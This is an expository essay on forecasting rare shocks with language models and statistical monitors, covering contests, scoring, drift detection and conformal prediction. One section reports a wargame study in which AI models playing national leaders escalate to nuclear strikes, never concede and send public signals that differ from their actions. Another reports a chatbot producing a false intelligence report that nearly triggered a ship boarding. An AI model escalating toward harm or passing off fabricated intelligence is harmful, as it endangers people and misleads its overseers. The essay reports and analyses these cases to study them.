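One proposal is to add emergency central bank lending that starts automatically, since officials who meet to discuss each case may be too slow. If every system can rely on support once prices fall by a certain amount, a strategy that pays off only after a larger fall is no longer worth following, whereas a trading halt only delays it. But investors who know about the support in advance have less reason to limit their risks in quiet times.

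## How language models handle unprecedented events and crises

A sales-forecasting program cannot respond to a lockdown until the sales figures change. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a very large amount of text and can use news of the lockdown on the day the government announces it. It can also use descriptions of earlier epidemics, wars and strikes, so it does not need sales records from a similar week. Systems built on language models now roughly match the best human forecasters on ordinary forecasting questions, but the evidence on rare, high-impact events is thinner and less favourable.

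### Reading about a shock as it unfolds

Several companies sell forecasting systems in which a program guides a language model through research on a question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of one from FutureSearch, which was asked how likely it was that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. The system read 16 websites within two minutes and answered 7 percent after five. Its explanation included an analogy with the Covid-19 lockdowns, when infections with rhinoviruses, a common cause of colds, fell only modestly and then rebounded, despite drastic changes in people's behaviour.

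Like Knight's manufacturer, the system had no similar cases against which to check its 7 percent. A language model can state a probability even without good evidence for it. Its built-in knowledge also stops where its training data end, so it has to look up anything later, and in the first hours of a shock it may find few reliable reports.

Further training can improve a language model's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often events happen. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to forecast disruptions from the news. Training cut its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, from about 17 percentage points to 5. This average covers all forecasts, so errors on the rarest disruptions could still be large.

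Estimates can also be well calibrated on average but have ranges that are too narrow. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of models estimated how often AI agents succeeded at cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. The estimates had calibration errors of only 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points, but the panels' plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test. A planner who prepared only for values inside those ranges would face a value outside them at least one time in five.

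### Results of live contests

Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting contests, reported in February that its selected Pro Forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI could overtake them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants.

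In July the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, on ForecastBench, the institute's regularly renewed set of questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity here means the two groups' results were statistically indistinguishable. Its author had written a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. The author now works with Preseen, a company that enters forecasting contests, but still compares tournament wins to exhibition matches.

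Some of the Cup's questions concerned shocks. According to Delo's *Umetna inteligenca zdaj prekaša najboljše človeške napovedovalce*, entrants had to forecast the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who had not been passengers on the ship *MV Hondius*. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions forecasts of when the Strait of Hormuz would reopen. Questions about the outbreak and the strait could be asked only after those shocks had begun, when news about them was already available. Success at forecasting how a known shock will develop is weak evidence that a system can forecast that one will occur.

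People responding to a crisis also need conditional forecasts, such as how far infections would fall if schools closed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year ago that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts consulted for the piece expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at these questions.

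### Why rare events hardly affect the rankings

A forecasting contest that uses the Brier score hardly penalises a tenfold error about a rare disaster. Suppose an event has a 1 percent chance of happening and an overconfident forecaster gives it 0.1 percent. This error adds (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081 to the forecaster's average penalty. Giving 60 percent to an event whose true chance is 70 percent adds (0.7 − 0.6)² = 0.01, over 120 times as much.

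The logarithmic score is stricter. If a forecaster gave probability *q* to what happened, the penalty is −ln(*q*). The mistake about the disaster now adds 0.014 to the average penalty, compared with 0.022 for the mistake about the likelier event. But nearly all of the extra penalty comes when the disaster happens, which is rare. In a contest with 20 independent questions of this kind, there is an 82 percent chance that no disaster occurs, in which case the overconfident forecaster scores better than the accurate one.

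By the rule of three, it takes about 300 such questions with no disasters to show that disasters happen less than 1 percent of the time. It takes more if the answers depend on the same event, such as the closure of one strait affecting oil, shipping and inflation.

Trading profits are weak evidence for the same reason. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio on Kalshi, a prediction market, had gained 6 percent since June on an initial $100,000, and that a Preseen developer turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. These gains may reflect skill, but a losing strategy can also produce a long run of wins. If a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening each time, a trader who repeatedly pays 97 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if it doesn't happen loses 2 cents per contract on average. That trader still has a 36 percent chance of winning 20 times in a row.

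### Forecasting growth that suddenly stops

The best direct evidence on extremes comes from *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a study by researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute. It tested 29 language models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.6, on quantities that grow ever faster and may then abruptly stop. For each forecast, a model gave five points of a probability distribution, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. By the model's estimate, the outcome had only a 10 percent chance of exceeding the 90th percentile.

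The researchers scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS),

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, y is the actual outcome, and 1[z ≥ y] is 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. It is the Brier score added up over every possible threshold z, and a lower score is better.

A score based on a single threshold can leave out errors that the CRPS includes. Suppose two models forecast measles cases and both give a 20 percent chance of more than 2,000. One puts its 90th percentile at 5,000 and the other at 1,000,000. If 1,000 cases occur, both get the same Brier score on whether cases exceed 2,000. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, which is 400 for the first model and 99,900 for the second.

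For each dataset, Merrill and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between models' general capability, measured by an index of standard tests, and the quality of their forecasts. A positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better. For short-range forecasts, the correlation was +0.67 in a simulated strategy game and +0.64 for measles. For long-range forecasts, the correlations were mostly negative.

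| Data | Correlation, long-range forecasts |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game | −0.42 |
| Measles in American states, 1928–1962 | −0.41 |
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Covid-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 American cities | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | −0.59 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a crash | +0.61 |

The last row shows that a crash alone does not cause the problem. In the other datasets, more capable models were better at recognising accelerating growth and extended it further, which raised the top of their range while the bottom stayed about the same. The Swiss flood model had the opposite fault, because its forecasts levelled off below floods that had occurred. In the strategy game, the effect was strongest for a state's treasury, the study's closest equivalent to a company's cash. The treasury fell by more than 40 percent from its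 peak in 91 percent of the simulated worlds.

When the researchers instead scored yes-or-no questions about the same game worlds, more capable models did better, with a correlation of +0.45. Existing benchmarks for language models, including ForecastBench, use this kind of scoring. It can therefore be true both that language models match superforecasters and that more capable models do worse at forecasting growth that stops.

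In severe measles seasons, the more capable models' higher upper estimates came closer to the actual peak, but they were less accurate in ordinary seasons, which were more common. As with record heat, a hospital that would rather prepare too often than too rarely might reasonably prefer such forecasts. But some errors were too large for the forecasts to be useful to anyone. Given price data from Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985–1989, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

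Merrill and colleagues also compared two sizes of Llama 3.1 before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. On simulated epidemics, this training made the error at least ten times larger for 41 percent of the series with the smaller model and 63 percent with the larger one. Both model size and assistant training therefore contributed to the larger errors.

The study is a limited guide to real crises. The researchers chose the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had already broken off, so those results do not show how often models fail this way. The measles data avoid that problem because they include every usable season before the vaccine. The effect did not appear for influenza, which grows less explosively. In the main tests the models received only numbers, whereas a forecasting system in use could also receive news of a planned lockdown or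 new currency. The researchers also mostly kept the models' step-by-step reasoning to a minimum, although in the strategy game the effect was stronger among models that reasoned at length.

### How tests on past events leak the answer

Developers can test a forecasting system on a past event in minutes by giving it only documents from before the event. They can then change its instructions and run the test again, whereas a human forecaster would remember the first attempt. But the model may have learned the outcome during training. For example, a model trained on data up to 2021 could recall whether a pandemic closed schools in 2020, so a correct answer wouldn't show that it can forecast.

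Search can leak answers too. A web page dated January 2020 may contain a paragraph added in April, and a search engine may rank an obscure early report highly because it later proved important. Test questions can also give hints, since few people would write one about a market in Wuhan if nothing had happened there. Even without these leaks, a developer who keeps adjusting a system until it does well on known events may be fitting it to those events.

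Leakage of past outcomes into training data is probably worst for shocks, because people write far more about a disaster than about a quiet week. Suppose a test contains 1,000 past questions, of which 10 ended in a shock, and the model has memorized the outcomes of the 8 most famous. It will appear to predict 80 percent of shocks with no false alarms, even if it would predict none in live use.

Leakage may affect one of Merrill and colleagues' results. When the researchers told the models which country the Covid-19 figures came from and when the series began, the correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39. More capable models may have made better use of their knowledge of epidemics, or they may have recalled more about the course of the pandemic. Recall does not guarantee a good forecast, though. The models identified the hyperinflation crises in 46 of 48 checks, but naming the crisis did not improve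 the correlation.

Metaculus points out that live forecasting questions avoid leakage because nobody knows the answers yet. However, researchers who use them have to wait for shocks to happen. The strategy game avoids leakage by generating new worlds, though success in an invented world may not carry over to the real one.

### Models as leaders in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested what models would choose to do in a crisis, which forecasting contests don't show. Three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. In earlier studies, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts, and Lamparth and colleagues (2024) found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

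Payne used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources and fear of a first strike. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action that did not have to match. Both sides acted at the same time, with options ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action had changed was told it was an accident.

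The table shows how often each model reached three levels of escalation.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident escalated an already extreme choice. Gemini chose it deliberately once. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

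In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used tactical nuclear weapons every time. If deadlines made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games only about 3 percent of the time. But the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the difference.

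Opponents failed to foresee GPT-5.2's change of behaviour. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, which an accident turned into all-out war. Gemini had cited this restraint when it forecast a conventional attack. In another game, Gemini correctly wrote in its reasoning that repeated empty threats might hide preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. Claude Opus 4.6 made a similar error when forecasting Brazilian prices. Its reasoning correctly noted that the pattern might break, but it forecast that the pattern would continue.

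These games are better evidence of how models reason under such rules than of what would happen in a real crisis. Every game ended with a winner, whereas real opponents can compromise or both lose. One side's description included a leader with a high tolerance for risk. Only models played, so the games can't show whether people under the same rules would have escalated less. Twenty-one games are too few to estimate how often a model would do something as rare as starting an all-out war.

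### The false report on a Chinese ship

A language model can affect a military decision without controlling any weapons. CNN described such a case on 18 September 2026 in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the American military. It warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

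According to Ynetnews, which summarises CNN's account, the error began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. That intelligence came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

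American forces were preparing to intercept the ship, with armed personnel getting ready to board and military planes in the air, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). Officials looked into the report more closely only just before the operation. They found that the analyst had produced it with the help of AI and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had almost started a war.

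The account relies on unnamed sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. CNN could not establish what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one.

Rare threats make this kind of mistake especially likely. Suppose one cargo in 10,000 contains parts for a nuclear weapon, and a chatbot recognises every such cargo but also raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the rest. Among 10,000 cargoes, it will flag the real one and about 100 harmless ones, so only about 1 percent of its alarms are right. A second check with the same error rate, if its errors were independent of the first's, would leave only the real cargo and about one harmless one flagged. The analyst's second use of AI only changed the format, which made the chatbot's guess look like the reports that commanders were used to trusting without checking whether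 it was right.

Officials told CNN that the government has no single set of rules for verifying information from AI before using it in operations. A rule requiring analysts to mark such information and trace it to its original source could have exposed the error before any aircraft took off.

The case does not show that chatbots make such mistakes more often than people do. American officials made a similar mistake in 1993, when they believed that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched its cargo in Saudi Arabia and found none.

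## Detecting a shock, falling back and preparing in advance

American officials discovered the mistake about the Chinese ship because they investigated the report before the boarding began. Few decision systems get that kind of check. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) observed in *Failing Loudly* that machine learning systems tend to fail silently when they receive unexpected inputs. An organisation can add a monitor that raises an alarm, but the alarm is useful only if it comes in time and somebody has already decided what the system should do next.

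### Tests on inputs

The simplest monitors compare new inputs with those in the training data. A distance test measures how far a case lies from the old average, usually in standard deviations. If a shop averaged 600 customers a day with a standard deviation of 100, a day with 1,000 customers is 4 standard deviations away. A density test estimates how common each combination of inputs was and flags the very rare ones. It can flag a day with few customers and high disinfectant sales, even if each figure is within its usual range.

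Other tests compare whole batches of cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test takes one input, such as how much each customer spends, and finds the largest gap between its old and new distributions,

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of cases at or below x. If 90 percent of old purchases were below $50 but only 60 percent of today's are, D is at least 0.3. The test raises an alarm if D is larger than chance would usually produce. With n old cases and m new ones, and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the limit is about 1.36 · √(1/n + 1/m). For 1,000 old cases and 200 new ones, that is 0.105.

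With a million cases in each batch, the limit for the KS test is only 0.002, so the test flags differences too small to matter. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice.

Small batches can cause false alarms too. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) tested five detectors on 30 simulated days on which nothing had changed. One was the population stability index (PSI), popular in credit scoring. It sorts an input into bins and adds up (q − p) · ln(q/p), where p and q are a bin's old and new shares. With 50 cases a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 a day, it did so on 1.6 days on average. The main reason is that with ten bins and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of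 about 0.18, close to the usual alarm limit of 0.2.

The KS test averaged less than one false alarm in 30 days. When Singh gradually shifted people's recorded ages, the test raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of the days. Another detector, MMD, had few false alarms but hardly ever detected the shift. A lockdown changes many inputs at once, so it should be much easier to detect than a gradual shift in age. It is harder to find out which models the change has damaged.

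### Cumulative sums of recent errors

A monitor can also watch the model's errors, which show the damage directly. The statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test in 1954, and many current monitors use a version of it. Each day the test updates a running total that cannot fall below zero,

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + e_t − μ − k),

where e_t is the latest error, μ is the normal error and k is a small allowance. An alarm sounds when the total passes a limit h. Suppose a shop's forecasts are normally off by 20 packs, k is 10 and h is 100. Errors of 15, 25, 40, 70 and 90 packs on successive days give totals of 0, 0, 10, 50 and 110, so the alarm sounds on the fifth day. A higher limit would give fewer false alarms but a later warning.

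*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a different test, which tracks the average loss over the whole run and controls the risk of a false alarm. This average reacts slowly after a long quiet period. If a system loses 1 a day for 1,000 days and then 50 on the first day of a shock, its average rises only from 1 to 1.05. The cumulative sum avoids this problem because its total stays near zero in quiet periods.

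Tests on errors need outcomes that are recorded correctly. In week 2 of the pasta example, the shop sold out, so the forecast looks 50 packs too high in the records when it was really 150 too low. A broken data feed can also look like a real change. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, point out that retraining is the wrong response to such a fault because the new model learns from corrupted data.

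### Intervals built from past errors

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval around each new forecast, and it works with any model. An analyst takes, say, 99 past cases that the model did not train on, records how far off each forecast was, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For intervals that should contain 90 percent of outcomes, the margin is the 90th error in the list. If that error is 33 packs, a forecast of 100 becomes an interval from 67 to 133. In general, with n past cases and an accepted miss rate of α, the margin is the error at position

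⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

If the new case resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 90 of those places are within the margin. The interval therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of containing the outcome, however poor the model is. The exact condition is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*). A lockdown breaks this condition because all the unusual days come at the end.

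The guaranteed 90 percent coverage is also an average over all days. If shocks fall on 1 percent of days, the intervals can miss on every one of those days and still average 90 percent coverage overall.

### Conformal prediction in the pandemic

*Conformal Prediction Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) used Covid-19 as a natural experiment to measure how far coverage falls. The data came from *SALT* (Klein, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) and contain 500,908 sales orders that one company entered in its business software between 2018 and 2020. The eight tasks were to fill in missing fields on an order, such as the plant that supplies the goods, so none was a demand forecast.

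Lee trained the models on orders from before February 2020 and aimed for 90 percent coverage. Because the outcomes were categories, each prediction was a set of possible values instead of an interval. Lee used half of the orders from February to June 2020 to set the margins and the other half to measure coverage before the main shift, and measured coverage again on orders from July to December. The figures are averages over 50 versions of each model.

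| Field to fill in | Possible values | Coverage, February–June 2020 | Coverage, July–December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms, single item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
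| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

The "before" period already includes the first months of the pandemic, so the table does not compare normal times with a shock. Lee also ran the same test on data from a year earlier, 2018 and 2019, and coverage fell by at most 2 percentage points. Ordinary ageing of the model therefore does not explain the collapse, but the records come from only one company, and some other change there in mid-2020 could have contributed. For at least two of the three worst fields, the model relied most on the order's ID number, which a careful designer would probably have left out, so a better-built system might have lost less coverage.

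Lee's peer-reviewed version, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, reports that standard input tests detected a shift in all eight tasks but could not distinguish disastrous shifts from harmless ones. In the three worst tasks, the models' confidence rose as coverage collapsed, so a system that fell back only when confidence was low would have kept operating.

A better warning sign was how heavily a model depended on a single input, which a company can check before using the model. Across 16 tasks from several fields, the rank correlation between this dependence and the loss of coverage was 0.85. The check worked for models built from decision trees, but the correlation was much weaker for neural networks.

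Lee reported in January that adaptive conformal prediction, which widens its sets after misses, did not help, but reversed this finding in the later version. The adaptive method recovered 48 to 72 percentage points of coverage in the three worst tasks, but mostly by including so many values that the sets were of little use. For the sales group, the sets contained 74 to 89 percent of the 459 possible values. Retraining every three months raised coverage for the shipping condition from 22 to 41 percent but hardly helped with the sales group.

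### Changes behind normal-looking inputs

All of these methods have trouble with the airline employee's loan application in April 2020. Tests on inputs find nothing unusual in it, and the cumulative sum and the conformal margin depend on outcomes that are not known until months later. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that standard tests comparing two samples cannot directly test whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed.

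Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, simulated this situation using a survey of mental health among technology workers. They changed the strength of the relations between variables while the inputs still looked normal. The share of the model's positive predictions that were correct fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 without reliably triggering an alarm. When outcomes arrived late, even monitors that used them raised the alarm late or not at all.

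Using an early substitute for the outcome can shorten the wait. Health researchers sometimes use readmission to hospital within 30 days in place of readmission within 90 days, and a lender could watch for missed first payments. But a shock can also make the substitute misleading. If the government lets borrowers postpone payments, missed payments may disappear while the borrowers' finances get worse.

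News can give an earlier warning than a statistical test. When airlines grounded their planes in March 2020, a person or a language model could have marked a lender's affected loans the same day, though without data on how many would default.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose shocks occur on 1 percent of days, and a monitor detects 80 percent of them but also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of normal days. The results over 10,000 days are as follows.

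| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Shock days | 80 | 20 |
| Normal days | 495 | 9,405 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, about 14 percent, are real. The absence of an alarm is more informative, since only 0.2 percent of days without one are shock days. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.8 percent.

The problem gets worse when shock days are consecutive. If the 100 shock days are two lockdowns of 50 days each, staff face 495 false alarms for two real events, and they may stop checking the alarms after the first hundred or so.

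Monitoring more inputs also adds false alarms. If a system tests 14 independent inputs a day, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one a day is 51 percent. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by 14, which makes real shifts harder to detect. Singh reports that the correction reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed counts are the same with and without it.

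An alarm that is right 14 percent of the time can still be worth acting on. It gives about 6.2 false alarms for every real one, so a response is worthwhile if it saves more than 6.2 times as much in a shock as it costs on a normal day. Inexpensive responses, such as a phone call to a supplier, easily meet that standard.

### What to do after an alarm

The right fallback depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. The table gives invented losses for a shop that has just received an alarm from the monitor described above.

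| Response | Loss on a normal day | Loss on a shock day | Average loss after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 1 | 50 | 7.8 |
| Widen safety margins | 1.2 | 40 | 6.6 |
| Switch to a simple rule | 3 | 25 | 6.1 |
| Stop ordering | 15 | 15 | 15 |

The simple rule does best here. If only 5 percent of alarms were real, wider margins would do better. Stopping would be best only if more than about 55 percent were real.

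Wider safety margins keep the system running but can become very expensive. In the earlier example, when the standard deviation of forecast errors rises from 20 to 120 packs, the safety stock needed for 95 percent coverage rises from 33 packs to about 197. If every shop tries to build up that much stock in the same week, the extra orders deepen the shortage.

A simple rule might be to order last year's quantity and sell each customer at most two packs. Such a rule helps only if its data or assumptions differ from the model's. Ordering whatever sold last week would repeat the model's mistake, because empty shelves distort last week's sales too.

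Referral to a person could fit almost anywhere in the table, depending on how well the person decides and how many cases arrive at once. If a monitor checked each of the roughly 26,000 daily orders at a Morrisons store and raised false alarms on 5 percent of them, staff would have to review about 1,300 orders on a normal day.

Stopping is a good fallback when waiting does little harm and the action is hard to undo, as with boarding a foreign ship. It is harmful when people depend on the system's output. For example, a supermarket that stops ordering food will run out. Stopping can also make a shock worse for others, as it did when online lenders stopped lending in March 2020 and when high-frequency traders withdrew during the flash crash.

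Milder forms of caution also have drawbacks. Sadeghian and colleagues tested a cautious policy on 13 data streams. When it detected signs of change, the policy retrained the model only if enough outcomes had arrived and the model had measurably got worse. Otherwise it kept the old model running and alerted a person. It also tried out each new model before full use and went back to the old one if the new one did worse.

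When the penalty for retraining was no larger than the penalty for one wrong prediction, dropping the trial stage, and with it the option of going back, improved the results on 11 of the 13 streams. When the penalty for retraining was larger, the cautious policy beat three simpler ones (retraining after every detection, retraining at fixed intervals, and doing nothing) on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. The comparison gave every wrong prediction the same penalty, so it is weak evidence about systems in which one mistake can be disastrous.

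### Training for the worst plausible distribution

A designer can also make a system less fragile before any alarm sounds. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training distribution. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the average loss under the worst distribution in a chosen set U,

min_θ max_{Q ∈ U} E_Q[L_θ],

where L_θ is the loss of a model with parameters θ and Q is a distribution in the set.

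Suppose one model has the machine's losses from the earlier example (1 on a normal day, 50 on a shock day) and a more cautious model has the person's (2 and 30). Shocks fell on 1 percent of past days, but the designer wants to prepare for shock rates of up to 20 percent. At 20 percent, the average daily losses are 10.8 and 7.6, so DRO selects the cautious model. (These equal the CVaR figures for the worst 5 percent of days, because both calculations give shock days 20 times their past weight.) If shocks stay at 1 percent, the cautious model loses 0.79 more a day on average, in exchange for smaller losses on shock days.

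A model that guards against too large a set of possible shifts becomes cautious about events that are very unlikely. Ai and Ren (2024) keep the set smaller when they build prediction intervals. They correct for the shift in inputs, which they can measure, and guard against the worst case only for changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, up to a fixed limit.

Robust training often makes models less accurate on ordinary data and does not always help with natural shifts. Many versions of distributionally robust optimization (DRO) only reweight past cases, so they cannot account for an event missing from the data, such as a lockdown. Other versions allow inputs to differ from the recorded ones, but the designer has to choose by how much.

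### Simulated extremes

Simulation can supply events that are missing from the record. In April 2026, researchers at the University of Chicago and New York University reported that as few as five simulated extreme events can substantially improve an AI weather model's forecasts of gray swans (GlobeNewswire, 2026). The claim fits the hidden-cyclone experiment by two of the researchers, Sun and Hassanzadeh, in which strong storms from one ocean improved forecasts in another. The announcement does not give the size of the improvement or the number of false alarms, which could rise if simulated extremes appear too often in training.

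Finding such events in a simulation takes a lot of computing. A heatwave that comes once in 10,000 years will appear about ten times in 100,000 simulated summers. Rare-event sampling finds them faster by concentrating computing on promising runs. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, started 400 simulations on 2 July and aimed to produce a week-long heatwave starting on 1 August, in either France or the American Midwest. At set times, a fast AI model forecast how hot each run would become. The algorithm copied the runs that were heading towards a heatwave and ended many of the others, and a physics-based model continued the remaining runs.

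Copying makes heatwaves artificially common, so the algorithm gives each copy a smaller weight. If it makes four copies of a run, for example, each counts for a quarter as much. The total weight of the runs that end in a heatwave still gives an unbiased estimate of the probability of a heatwave.

With 400 runs, the method accurately estimated heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years, while ordinary simulation using the same amount of computation was accurate only for heatwaves up to about as rare as once in 50 years. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the method was roughly 100 times more efficient, although by one measure the gain for France was much smaller. The AI model on its own was wrong even about heatwaves expected once a decade, but this did not bias the final estimates because its forecasts only determined which runs to copy.

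Lancelin and colleagues used a simplified climate model without global warming, and did not test whether its rare heatwaves match real ones. They also had to choose the event in advance.

The method in *Gray Swan Factory* also needs a target, and it gives no probabilities. Its altered version of 2022's Hurricane Fiona turned towards the American coast with a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Hurricane Sandy. None of 1,000 similarly sized random changes to the starting conditions produced a storm close to this one, so such a storm is presumably very unlikely. An emergency planner can use it as a test case without knowing its probability, but a developer who adds it to training data has to decide how often it should appear.

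Retailers have a harder task, since no physics-based model of panic buying exists. They can simulate a rush only by assuming how customers and suppliers will behave, and a system trained on those simulations will learn the assumptions too.

### Stress tests and events nobody imagined

A stress test does not need a probability either. It applies a harsh change to the system and measures what happens. Lafrance and colleagues look for the breaking point, the smallest change that pushes performance below an acceptable level,

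δ_crit = min { |δ| : M(δ) < τ },

where δ is the relative change in a relation, M is the model's performance and τ is the lowest acceptable level. To find it, they build a simulation of how the data arise, weaken or strengthen one relation in small steps, and test the model on new data at each step. If the model fails once a relation has weakened by 35 percent, its owners know what to watch for. The answer is only as good as the simulation, which leaves out any cause its designers did not include.

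Simulations can help prepare for a black swan, even though every simulation starts with somebody's idea of what might happen. Many different causes have the same effects, so a retailer that tests what happens when half its deliveries fail is partly prepared for a pandemic, a strike or a blocked canal, even if it didn't think of all three.

Bank stress tests before the pandemic partly support this argument. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for American banks, published in February 2020, was a deep recession in which unemployment peaked at 10 percent. Actual unemployment reached 14.7 percent that April because of a pandemic, which the scenario did not include. The large banks survived, partly because the capital they held against a recession could absorb losses from any cause, and partly because government aid to borrowers kept those losses down.

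Reserves help much less when a shock changes the available options or the goals, as happened to Amazon in March 2020, because someone then has to make new decisions no matter how much stock is in the warehouses.

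## What human judgement adds in a shock, and where it fails

When a shock forces an organisation to make new decisions, people may have relevant information that its models lack. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the classic example in 1954. A formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then somebody learns that he has broken his leg. The formula has no variable for broken legs, which are too rare to matter in its data, but anyone who hears the news can tell that he will stay at home.

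People can reach that conclusion without records of earlier broken legs because they understand what a broken leg does. Similarly, a caterer who hears on Thursday that offices will close on Monday can cut the forecast for office lunches to almost nothing, days before sales change. People can also change the goal, as Amazon did in March 2020 when it put higher-priority goods first.

### Real and imagined broken legs

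Meehl thought people should rarely overrule formulas. The same book reviewed about 20 comparisons between clinicians' predictions and simple statistical ones, on matters such as academic success and reoffending. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), note that the statistical predictions were more accurate in almost every case, although the clinicians had more information. They also cite a review from 2000 of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 studies and people in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference.

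Part of the explanation, which Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust gave in 1989, is that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula find too many exceptions to it.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are broken legs, and a formula gets all 10 wrong but predicts 90 percent of the other cases correctly. A person spots all 10 broken legs but also overrules the formula in 40 ordinary cases. This corrects 10 predictions in the broken-leg cases and 4 in the ordinary ones, but spoils 36 that were already correct. The total number of correct predictions falls from 891 to 869. At these rates, the person improves on the formula only by overruling it in 12 or fewer ordinary cases.

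In a shock, exceptions become common. If 100 of the 1,000 cases were broken legs and the person spotted them all, the person would make 68 more correct predictions than the formula, even with the same 40 mistakes. A planner whose overrides do harm in ordinary years can therefore be useful in a crisis, even if their judgement has not improved.

### When to trust intuition

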